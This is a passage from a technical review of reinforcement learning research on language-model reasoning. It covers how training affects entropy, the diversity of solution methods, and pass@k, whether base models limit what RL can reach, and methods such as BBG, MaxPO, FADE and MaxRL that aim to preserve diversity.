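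Fu and colleagues propose rewarding only the entropy that comes from correct answers:

$$H_{\text{eff}}=-\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y)\log\pi(y).$$

A wrong answer adds nothing to this sum, and a rare correct answer is reinforced more strongly than a common one. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised accuracy from 48.4% to 50.6% on the smaller model and from 58.9% to 61.1% on the larger one. Pass@32 rose by 1.5 and 1.3 points, respectively. When training was repeated with three random seeds, accuracy gains ranged from 1.9 to 2.4 points.

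They also measured diversity of method on 441 problems that both versions of the larger model had solved at least eight times. Across eight correct solutions per problem, the version trained with ordinary GRPO used an average of 2.31 distinct methods, and the version trained with the new bonus used 2.68. Taking the same number of correct solutions from each version keeps higher accuracy from inflating the count. The count depends on embeddings, which often reflect phrasing instead of method, but the researchers used human labels to tune how solutions were grouped, and the grouping did well when they checked it on separate pairs of solutions.

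The experiment shows that training can increase both accuracy and the variety of methods, but it does not show that the variety caused the gain in accuracy. The bonus also strengthens the reward for any correct answer, especially a long one, because each token lowers an answer's probability. Either effect could improve accuracy without any contribution from new methods.

### Can lowering entropy help?

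Several studies improved accuracy by lowering entropy instead. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) trained models to reduce their entropy without showing them any correct answers. Performance improved across several model families on math benchmarks and graduate-level science questions. Some of the largest gains came from Qwen2.5-Math models that started near zero because they often failed to follow instructions, so part of the improvement probably came from following the required format. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of this approach in language models after pre-training.

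Lowering entropy can work much like majority voting. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time on two thirds of a test's problems. On the rest, it answers correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 70%. Its overall accuracy is 50%. If training makes it always give its most likely answer, accuracy rises to 67%, but pass@8 falls from 98% to 67%. Lowering entropy can therefore improve accuracy while greatly reducing coverage.

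It also matters which tokens a model becomes more confident in. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* found that accuracy was most closely related to confidence in the last few tokens of a response. A model can become more confident in its final answer and still reach it by different methods.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, giving each attempt a 50% chance of a reward whether or not it was correct. The model's entropy fell when training used *clipping*, a standard part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability, and rose without clipping. Accuracy on MATH500 often improved while entropy was rising and sometimes got worse while it was falling.

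The result also depended on the model and the training problems. R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved with clipping. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply when training became unstable. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much, while two stronger models made early progress on the same problems. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that lower entropy helps a strong model on easy problems, where its likely answers are mostly right, but can make a weaker model more likely to repeat its mistakes.

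Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that a rise or fall in entropy does not determine whether performance improves. Their experiments support this but do not fully explain why random rewards helped. Their theoretical model implies that correct attempts get no advantage on average, so it explains why stronger models train more steadily but not why they improve. Other researchers have found that Qwen-Math models had probably seen MATH500 problems before, so some of the gain on that test could come from recalling solutions. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that recall can't be the whole explanation, because a weaker Qwen-Math model did not improve as much.

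### A few uncertain tokens

Average entropy also doesn't show where in an answer a model is uncertain. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that a small minority of high-entropy tokens accounts for most of what a model gains from RLVR. The model's choices at these tokens determine the direction of the rest of its reasoning. Most other tokens have low entropy.

GRPO's update rule helps explain this. An update changes the score of a chosen token roughly in proportion to its advantage times 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Suppose an answer has 195 tokens with a probability of 99.9% and five with a probability of 50%. The five uncertain tokens account for 93% of the total change in the scores of chosen tokens but are only 2.5% of the answer.

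This supports keeping several options open at important decisions rather than raising entropy everywhere. In the worked example, balancing the two methods at one token was enough to raise pass@8 to almost 100%. But high entropy alone does not identify an important decision. Entropy can also be high because two synonyms both fit, or because the model predicts the next token poorly.

### Entropy in correct and incorrect answers

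*Not All Entropy Is Equal* separates useful uncertainty from the rest by splitting the entropy of a model's complete answers into three parts:

$$H=h(p)+p\,H_{\text{correct}}+(1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Here p is the model's chance of success on the problem, h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with that probability, and the other two terms measure the spread among correct answers and the spread among incorrect ones. The same fall in total entropy could mean that the model makes fewer kinds of mistakes or that it gives fewer kinds of correct answers.

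Average token entropy can also fall because a model succeeds more often. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six reinforcement learning methods. In all 12 trained models, incorrect attempts had higher token entropy than correct attempts at the same problems, and the difference was statistically clear in ten. Suppose token entropy is 0.3 in correct attempts and 0.5 in incorrect ones. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, the average falls from 0.42 to 0.34 even though the correct answers are as varied as before.

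*Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) uses a similar distinction in training, with a method meant to preserve the entropy associated with successful attempts and reduce the entropy associated with failures.

Narrowing can lower pass@k more than it lowers accuracy. One of the six methods, GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero early in training. Its accuracy on MATH500 was 2.8 points below ordinary GRPO's on the smaller model and 0.8 points below on the larger one, but its pass@64 was 7.4 and 3.4 points lower. GTPO also preserved the least variety in solution methods at both sizes, with 84% and 86% of the starting model's effective number.

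Trained models that kept more working methods generally had higher pass@64. The rank correlation was 0.81 across six smaller models and 1.00 across five larger ones, but these are small samples and each model was trained only once. Models that kept more methods were not reliably more accurate. EP-GRPO, the training method that preserved the most variety, was less accurate on MATH500 than ordinary GRPO at the smaller size and slightly more accurate at the larger one. The number of working methods a model retains is therefore a more promising predictor of the benefit of extra samples than its total entropy, though it is much harder to measure during training.

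## Is the starting model a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can reach?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it already solves some of the time. The claimed ceiling is practical, because every answer has a nonzero probability but some solutions are too rare for training ever to sample. Both sides test for this ceiling by comparing pass@k at large k before and after training.

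### Base models catch up at large k

The main evidence for a ceiling comes from Yue and colleagues, who compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families (7 to 32 billion parameters) with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. On six math benchmarks, the trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem. As attempts increased to tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. With 128 attempts, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the Minerva benchmark than its trained version did. The pattern was the same for programming problems and questions about images, although the starting models there had already been fine-tuned.

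Training Qwen2.5-7B increased both the number of Minerva problems it solved on almost every attempt and the number it never solved. This made it more like model B in the earlier example. On AIME 2024, almost all the problems that a trained model solved were also solved by its base model.

Yue and colleagues also asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, they measured the perplexity of 16 solutions from each model, which reflects the average probability the base model gives each token. The trained model's solutions were among the most likely under the base model. But the sample is small, and an average over tokens can hide one unlikely token that the solution depends on. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives one of them a one-in-a-million probability, that token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

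Lost entropy explains only part of the crossover. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved pass@k slightly, but pass@k stayed below the base model's. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of eight also helped only slightly. A very weak KL penalty, which in theory should help preserve rare correct answers, left accuracy about the same but greatly reduced pass@128.

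A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, clearly beat the base model at every k. The same network could learn to solve more problems when the solutions came from outside, so the limit did not come from the model's size.

### Problems gained and lost

ProRL, the small model given unusually long reinforcement learning, provides evidence against a ceiling. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says ProRL's developers reported that long training expanded what the model could solve, including tasks on which the starting model failed even with many attempts. The training combined GRPO with a KL penalty and periodically reset the penalty's reference model, so the model could keep moving away from its starting point. The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, not a base model.

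Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested this claim problem by problem. They gave ProRL and its starting model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each problem and recorded which of the two solved it at least once. They did the same for other trained models, but with only 256 attempts per problem for OLMo-2. The table gives the number of problems in each group.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
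|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2, 1B (math only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

After training, every model had lost more problems than it had gained, though for Phi-4 the difference is small enough to be chance. But the starting models already solved most of the problems, so there were more problems to lose than to gain. ProRL's starting model solved 2,563 problems and missed 841. After training, it had lost 7% of the solved problems and gained 6% of the missed ones. For the four larger models, the share of missed problems gained was higher than the share of solved problems lost. The net loss is therefore weak evidence that unsolved problems are especially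 hard to reach.

The 48 gains do not prove expansion either. Testing the same model twice would also produce some gains and losses, because a problem that it solves once in several thousand attempts may be solved in one test and not in the other. Chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it may explain some of ProRL's gains, but it cannot explain most of the large excess of losses.

Results on individual tasks are clearer. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% of the problems with one attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On puzzles about counting legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024. Of the 48 problems ProRL gained, 39 were outside math, which fits its developers' claim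 that long training can expand a model's abilities on some tasks.

The loss of solvable problems also depends on the training method. Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and another with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the same set of problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 63% of Minerva, the SFT version 67% and the DAPO version 55%. But with one attempt, the DAPO version solved 41% and the SFT version 36%.

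### What failure in k attempts can show

A model that repeatedly fails a problem may still have a small chance of solving it. After 128 failures, its success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, and after 16,384 failures it could be as high as about 0.018%. A model trained with GRPO can sometimes learn from problems like these, since a long training run may sample each one many times.

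In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions directly, without reasoning first. Before training, they sampled 128 answers to each question. On the test questions where none of those answers was correct, the trained models' most likely answer was correct 6% to 13% of the time. None of the test questions asked about a fact in the training set, so the models had not simply memorised the answers during training.

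Questions that the model initially failed on every attempt also made the best training data. The researchers grouped questions by the model's starting success rate and trained a separate model on an equal number from each group. Training on questions with no correct answers in 128 attempts achieved, on average, 83% of the gain from training on the full dataset. Training on questions with 3 to 64 correct answers achieved 70%, and training on those with more than 64 achieved 31%. Rewards on the hardest questions were very rare at first but rose steadily as training reinforced the few successes.

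This weakens the case for a ceiling at any particular k but does not show that reinforcement learning taught the models new facts. With 256 attempts per question, the original models nearly matched the trained ones, so they could already produce most of the facts occasionally. On SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4% to 5% accuracy, reinforcement learning barely changed the results.

Large k also has the opposite problem, because lucky guesses count as solutions. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would be right at least once on 64% of the problems with 1,024 attempts, and on more than 99.9% with 8,192. Language models don't guess at random, but a model whose wrong answers vary more has more chances to hit the right number without a valid solution. Comparisons at very large k may therefore favour the base model simply because its answers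 vary more. Wu, Xuan and colleagues report that ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 with 8,192 attempts, while an early version of ProRL solved 83.3%. The difference is three problems, and the researchers acknowledge that even rare false passes can affect results with that many attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one valid solution to five of six problems, with a seventh unclear, and the trained model to four of six. Lucky guesses were therefore not the main explanation on GSM8K, but a few could matter on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Their programming results are more convincing, because a guess is very unlikely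 to pass a full set of tests.

### Room to improve, and problems of the right difficulty

Researchers rarely know what a large model's pre-training data contained, so they cannot tell whether a skill is new to the model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. (This is a different Yue from the one who led the crossover study.) The number of operations determined a problem's difficulty. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

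Pre-training used problems with 2 to 10 operations. The model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost never those with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range they trained on. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 rose both on problems of that difficulty and on the harder ones. The largest improvement they report is 42%.

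They conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only if pre-training left room for improvement and the training problems are at the "edge of competence", where the model fails most of the time but not always. This condition matches the arithmetic of mixed groups. It also suggests that many benchmarks cannot show this kind of gain. The small model's pass@128 was already close to its maximum on problems with 2 to 10 operations, so it could hardly rise. In the comparison of SFT with DAPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 96.4% of MATH500 and all 40 problems from AMC 2023 within 256 attempts before any further training, so training could not raise its pass@256 on AMC 2023.

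In another experiment, the researchers varied how much of the pre-training data used a second setting for the problems, such as schools instead of zoos. The pre-training data included only the simplest problems in that setting. Reinforcement learning then used problems of every difficulty in both settings. If the second setting made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less, the model failed to learn it. At 1%, the model improved even on problems with 20 operations. The starting model therefore did limit what reinforcement learning could reach, but very little relevant pre-training was enough to lift that limit.

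Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, reached a similar conclusion about combining skills. They created biographies of fictional people and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions about them. The test questions required two skills, recalling facts learned in training and using facts supplied with the question. For example, a question might ask for the business partner of a newspaper's new editor, where the prompt names the editor and the model must recall the partner.

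A model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on combined questions scored 90% on familiar types of question but only 18% on those with relationships it had never been trained to use. A model trained with SFT on the two skills separately scored 35% and 24%, respectively. Reinforcement learning on combined questions then greatly improved the model that had learned both skills separately, but barely improved the model that had started with combined questions. Models that had learned only one of the skills also generalised poorly after the same reinforcement learning.

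Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can create new skills by combining old ones. Whether this exceeds the starting model's ceiling depends on what counts as new. The model that had learned both skills already answered some combined questions correctly before reinforcement learning, so higher accuracy alone doesn't rule out sharpening. The experiment shows that a starting model's accuracy on a task can be a poor guide to how much it will learn. The model with 90% accuracy on familiar questions gained almost nothing, while the one with 35% gained a great deal.

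### Reinforcement learning during pre-training

The choice of starting model can also determine whether a result looks like expansion or sharpening. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved versions along the way. From each version, they tried reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

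Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model after only 4 billion tokens of pre-training raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. Some runs on such early checkpoints did not improve at all, and the reported figures exclude them. When SFT came first, as is usual, it greatly raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands a base model's abilities and that sharpening occurs only after SFT.

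Yet from about 10 billion tokens of pre-training, direct reinforcement learning reached about the same pass@1 and pass@32 as SFT followed by reinforcement learning. When SFT came first, it had already raised pass@32, so reinforcement learning added little to it. SFT alone, on about 23 solutions per problem, achieved a higher pass@32 than direct reinforcement learning.

SFT cannot fully explain sharpening, because the math models that Yue and colleagues studied went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning and still fell behind their base models at large k. Those models were larger and may have seen much more relevant math in pre-training, which would have left less room for reinforcement learning to expand what they could solve. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts. Many of the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found came after more than 32, so the base model in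 Bansal and colleagues' study might still have caught up with more attempts.

A base version's pass@k was a good predictor of its pass@k after reinforcement learning, on both GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. This fits the idea that coverage limits what training can achieve, but later versions had also learned more in other ways. On MATH, direct reinforcement learning was less effective than SFT. A 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the smaller one before and after reinforcement learning but did not gain more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly math and reasoning text to the smaller model's pre-training substantially increased its gain. Pre-training data therefore affected the limit on reinforcement learning more than model size did.

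### Finishing, reliability and reach

Token limits can also make reinforcement learning seem to add abilities when it has mainly made answers shorter. An attempt that runs out of tokens before the model answers counts as a failure. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their starting models, all of which already reasoned at length. Yang splits each change in accuracy into three parts:

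- *Finishing* is the part due to answering within the token limit more often.
- *Reliability* is the part due to being right more often once finished.
- *Reach* is what the trained model scores on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

To illustrate the first two parts, suppose a model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 70% of those right, so its accuracy is 42%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 75% of those right, so its accuracy is 67.5%. If reach is zero, finishing accounts for 22.5 points of the gain (0.30 × 0.75) and reliability for 3 points (0.60 × 0.05).

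With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, whether the models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the changes in accuracy on physics and math problems. Yang then gave the starting models 64,000 tokens on problems where the trained models had finished more often and scored higher. On the problems selected at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models' accuracy rose from 44% to 80%, above the 68% the trained models had scored at that limit. On the problems selected at 8,000 tokens, it rose from 38% to 59%, below the trained models' 65%.

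Sixteen of the 20 models were trained from a starting model that almost always finished within the token limit used in training. Their gain on physics came mostly from reliability, which added 3.2 points on average, while finishing added 0.2. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets.

A model can fail a problem eight times and still be able to solve it, so Yang subtracts the number of problems that only the starting model solved. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The starting model got 56 more attempts at 121 of them and solved 87. After more sampling and a reading of the solutions, only five of the 144 still counted as problems the trained model had solved and the starting model had not.

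The trained models' reasoning also contained little new. On 28 problems that the trained model solved more often than the starting model, a language model identified 26 decisive steps in the trained model's solutions, then searched for them in the starting model's other attempts and found all 26. In 17 cases, some of the starting model's wrong attempts also included the step but failed to carry it through.

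If the starting model never solved a problem but ran out of tokens even once, Yang counts the trained model's success there as finishing or reliability, not reach. Such problems account for about a tenth of the gain where the starting model usually finished, and about a third elsewhere. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the trained models got right. Counting these problems as unsolved would raise reach to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, but leave it below 2 points for the other models checked. ProRL v2 also accounts for two of the five physics successes that held up, so it remains the best candidate among these models for real expansion beyond the starting model.

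### Different choices at 4% of tokens

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, a good search of the base model's answers should achieve much the same result. Sun and colleagues tried many ways of sampling and searching with Qwen2.5-7B. On MATH500, a suitable method with enough attempts closely matched the trained model's pass@k. A power law for the number of attempts, combined with a rule for choosing the method, predicted the trained model's scores with an average error of 3.4 points. The predictions were almost as accurate for models they had not used to develop it. They tested only up to 16 attempts, so the result is better evidence about gains at small k than about a ceiling.

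*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that search was less successful on harder problems. It tested power sampling, which favours complete answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. Power sampling improved three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH500. On AIME problems, it gave no consistent improvement over always taking the most likely token, although reinforcement learning nearly doubled Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy there. Favouring the base model's most likely answers therefore could not alone explain reinforcement learning's gain on hard problems, at least with this search method and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

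To find where the gain came from, the researchers combined the base and trained models. At each step, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If these tokens differed, they used the trained model's token, and otherwise they sampled from the base model. The tokens differed at only about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, accuracy was 10.0% for the base model, 19.3% for the trained model and 18.4% for the combination, which recovered about 90% of the gain.

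Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain. Later replacements mattered more, and most of them changed ordinary words rather than obvious signs of reflection such as "Wait". Using fixed rules to make the base model write "Wait" lowered its accuracy.

Changing a few tokens can redirect a whole solution. The combination's answers were almost twice as long as the base model's, even though the base model wrote 96% of the tokens. This makes it hard to say whether a solution was "already in" the base model, because almost every step may be likely under that model while the few choices that lead to success are unlikely.

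The combined model also solved more problems with many attempts. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B in a separate, larger run.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Combined | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

This counts as sharpening by the usual test because the trained model's lead disappears by 256 attempts. Yet the trained model's token choices helped the base model solve more problems than either model did alone. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. A trained model's own pass@k can therefore understate the value of what it learned.

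Lost diversity is a plausible reason. Over 16 answers per problem, the base model gave an average of 9.4 distinct final answers, the trained model 8.0 and the combination 8.8. But the researchers caution that their results do not establish this as the cause. The results also do not show that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could not have produced. The combination runs both models at every step, so the comparison matches the number of attempts but not the amount of compute.

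### Larger models and longer training

The evidence on scale is mixed. In Yang's study, four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had more reach on physics than any of the smaller ones, with gains of 0.9 to 1.3 points. Some of this came from the automatic grader, which rejected correct answers because of their form more often for larger models. A more lenient grader reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's reach from 1.3 points to 0.4. In the counts by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, the two 14-billion-parameter models lost less than 1% of the problems their starting models had solved, compared with 7% for ProRL v2, but they differed from ProRL v2 in training as well as size.

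Longer training did not reliably bring more problems within reach either. Across 16 models in Yang's study, the number of training steps was almost unrelated to reach on problems the trained model solved in at least half of its attempts. ProRL v2, trained for 3,000 steps, did unusually well, but its training data and algorithm also differed from those of the other models. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that models can start failing newly solved problems again as training continues.

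Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could surpass the base model, and suggest that letting a model act in an environment over many turns might help. A model that runs code or looks up information receives text it did not generate, which can lead it to answers it would almost never have reached alone. The paper's experiments used single-turn problems and models with at most 32 billion parameters. The results support a practical limit for the training methods tested, but cannot establish one for much larger training runs or for agents that learn by interacting with an environment.

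## Can diversity be protected or recovered, and do the gains follow?

If lost diversity limits what extra samples and further training can add, preventing or reversing the loss should preserve or restore the gains. Some remedies, such as weight averaging, gentler fine-tuning losses and annotation-anchored training, act before reinforcement learning starts. Others change reinforcement learning itself or change only how the model is sampled. Most remedies of these last two kinds raise pass@k, but their effect on pass@1 is less consistent. Few studies check whether a model that has kept its diversity learns more from further training.

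### Updates on problems the model already solves

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that reinforcement learning spends most of its updates where pass@k has nothing left to gain. A small increase in the success rate p on a problem raises pass@k by that increase times

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

For k = 256, this factor is 256 when p is close to zero, about 20 when p is 1%, and practically zero when p is 1/8. So if the model solves a problem in even one of eight training attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably near 100% already. Further updates on the problem can't raise pass@256 much, but they still concentrate probability on the solutions the model samples most often. Chen, Zheng and colleagues call this *overtraining*.

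Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, with eight attempts per problem. The share of problems with at least seven correct attempts rose from 16% to 64%. After epoch 5, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

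This run used REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, so it also learned from groups in which every attempt passed. GRPO does not learn from those groups, but it also lowered pass@256, from 96.2% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 53.3% to 46.7% on AIME 2025. The account is also incomplete, because settling on one working solution to a problem does no harm on that problem. The losses must come from other problems, and the experiments do not show how.

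To test this account, the researchers trained separate models, each only on problems with a given number of successes in eight attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks, and training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. This fits the prediction, but the type of update varied along with the difficulty of the problems. When all eight attempts fail, training can only push down wrong answers, and when all eight succeed, it can only push up right ones. Penalising failures spreads probability out whatever the difficulty of the problem, so the type of update could explain part of the result.

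Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), estimates how much each problem can still add to pass@k and weights its updates accordingly. With their setting of eight attempts and k = 16, the weight is 6.0 for a problem with no successes, 2.1 for one success, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three. BBG ignores problems with four or more. The researchers combined it with an existing method that cuts the reward for successes to 0.3. The table shows pass@1 / pass@256, in percent, for that method with and without BBG.

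| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| Smaller reward for success, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| The same, stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

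BBG kept almost all of the gain in pass@1 without lowering pass@256. On three of the benchmarks, pass@1 was 0.9 to 1.8 points lower than with the same method without BBG, and pass@256 only matched the base model's, so BBG mostly prevented a loss. The ten-point rise on AIME is three problems out of 30. Stopping after five epochs recovered much of the lost pass@256 with a quarter of the training, but it reduced pass@1 more than BBG did. Holding entropy near its starting value had also raised pass@k in math, without lowering accuracy. Chen, Zheng and colleagues did not train the BBG model further, so whether more training would have improved it is unknown.

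### Training for success in several attempts

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises pass@1. Training on pass@k instead multiplies each problem's contribution by the same factor as before, $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) compares several objectives by the weight they give a problem, and the table shows the weights calculated from their formulas at four success rates.

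| Success rate | Pass@1 | GRPO | Pass@8 | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 100 |
| 5% | 1 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 20 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.6 | almost 0 | 1.1 |

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, it gives a problem that the model solves 95% of the time as much weight as one it solves 5% of the time. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this weighting contributes to the decline in pass@k when the training set contains many easy problems. Pass@8, by contrast, gives almost no weight to a problem once the model solves it half the time.

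In practice, training has to estimate these weights from a handful of attempts. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, do this for max@K, the expected best reward among K attempts, which equals pass@K when rewards are pass-or-fail. The advantage of attempt i is

$$A_i=u_i-v_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the average best reward over all sets of K attempts that include i, and $v_i$ is the average over all sets of K that leave it out.

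With K = 2 and a group of eight attempts, a single success gets an advantage of 1, because every pair that includes it succeeds and every pair without it fails. Each failure gets −1/7. If four attempts succeed, each success gets 2/7 and each failure −2/7. If seven succeed, all the advantages are zero, because any two attempts include a success. With K = 1, which is ordinary training, a success would get 1, 4/7 and 1/7 in the three cases. The objective rewards a rare success whatever method it used, so it protects variety in method only indirectly.

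Takashiro and colleagues compared their version, MaxPO, with PKPO, an earlier method for the same objective whose advantages are never negative. MaxPO improved average pass@256 on five math benchmarks by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It outperformed GRPO and an entropy-based method at moderate and large k, but GRPO remained competitive at very small k.

In a broader comparison at Meta, *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter model on 25,000 competitive programming problems with many different weightings, then tested them on new programming problems and on AIME. As training went on, pass@k rose less steeply with k under every weighting except those based on pass@k. Those weightings also ended with the highest pass@100 on both kinds of test at both model sizes.

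Concentrating on hard problems makes learning noisier because it leaves fewer useful attempts in each batch, and the supply of such problems shrinks as the model improves. Among weightings that differed only in the difficulty they favoured, both pass@1 and pass@100 were highest when training focused on problems the model solved 30% to 50% of the time. Decugis and colleagues also cite an analysis by Barakat and colleagues (2026) in which training for pass@k and training for pass@1 push the model in opposite directions.

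Their own method, FADE, begins with hard problems and moves towards medium ones as the success rate rises. Once entropy falls below a target, it gives failures more weight. On programming problems, FADE beat GRPO and the best fixed weightings of two other kinds at every k. It also reached its best pass@1 score earlier than the best fixed weighting, by 20,000 training steps on the smaller model and 2,000 on the larger one. The timing of the extra weight on failures matters, because weightings that emphasised failures from the start kept entropy high and learned fast at first, but their pass@100 later fell. Other methods that rely heavily on penalising failures, such as BBG, may have the same problem, since Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested BBG on only one training set.

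Maximum likelihood training is the clearest case where pass@1, pass@k and later learning all improve. It maximises the average logarithm of p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients of pass@k for every k, each weighted by 1/k. The practical version, MaxRL, changes one line of GRPO so that each reward's difference from the mean is divided by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, that attempt gets an advantage of 7 under MaxRL and 2.65 under GRPO. If four succeed, each gets an advantage of 1 under both methods.

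Tajwar and colleagues trained the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on about 50,000 math problems, using MaxRL and GRPO. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's pass@1, and its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect verifier, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL for the same result. During training, MaxRL produced at least one correct attempt on a larger share of the problems than GRPO did, and this lead persisted, which fits the argument about mixed groups.

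MaxRL improves more slowly than GRPO at first. When a 360-million-parameter model was trained on GSM8K for 50 epochs, GRPO reached its highest pass@1 after about 10 epochs, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30. MaxRL kept improving to the end and reached a higher peak. The result links better pass@k to continued learning, but it doesn't show that diversity is the cause. Giving hard problems more weight could teach the model to solve more of them even if its solutions to each became no more varied.

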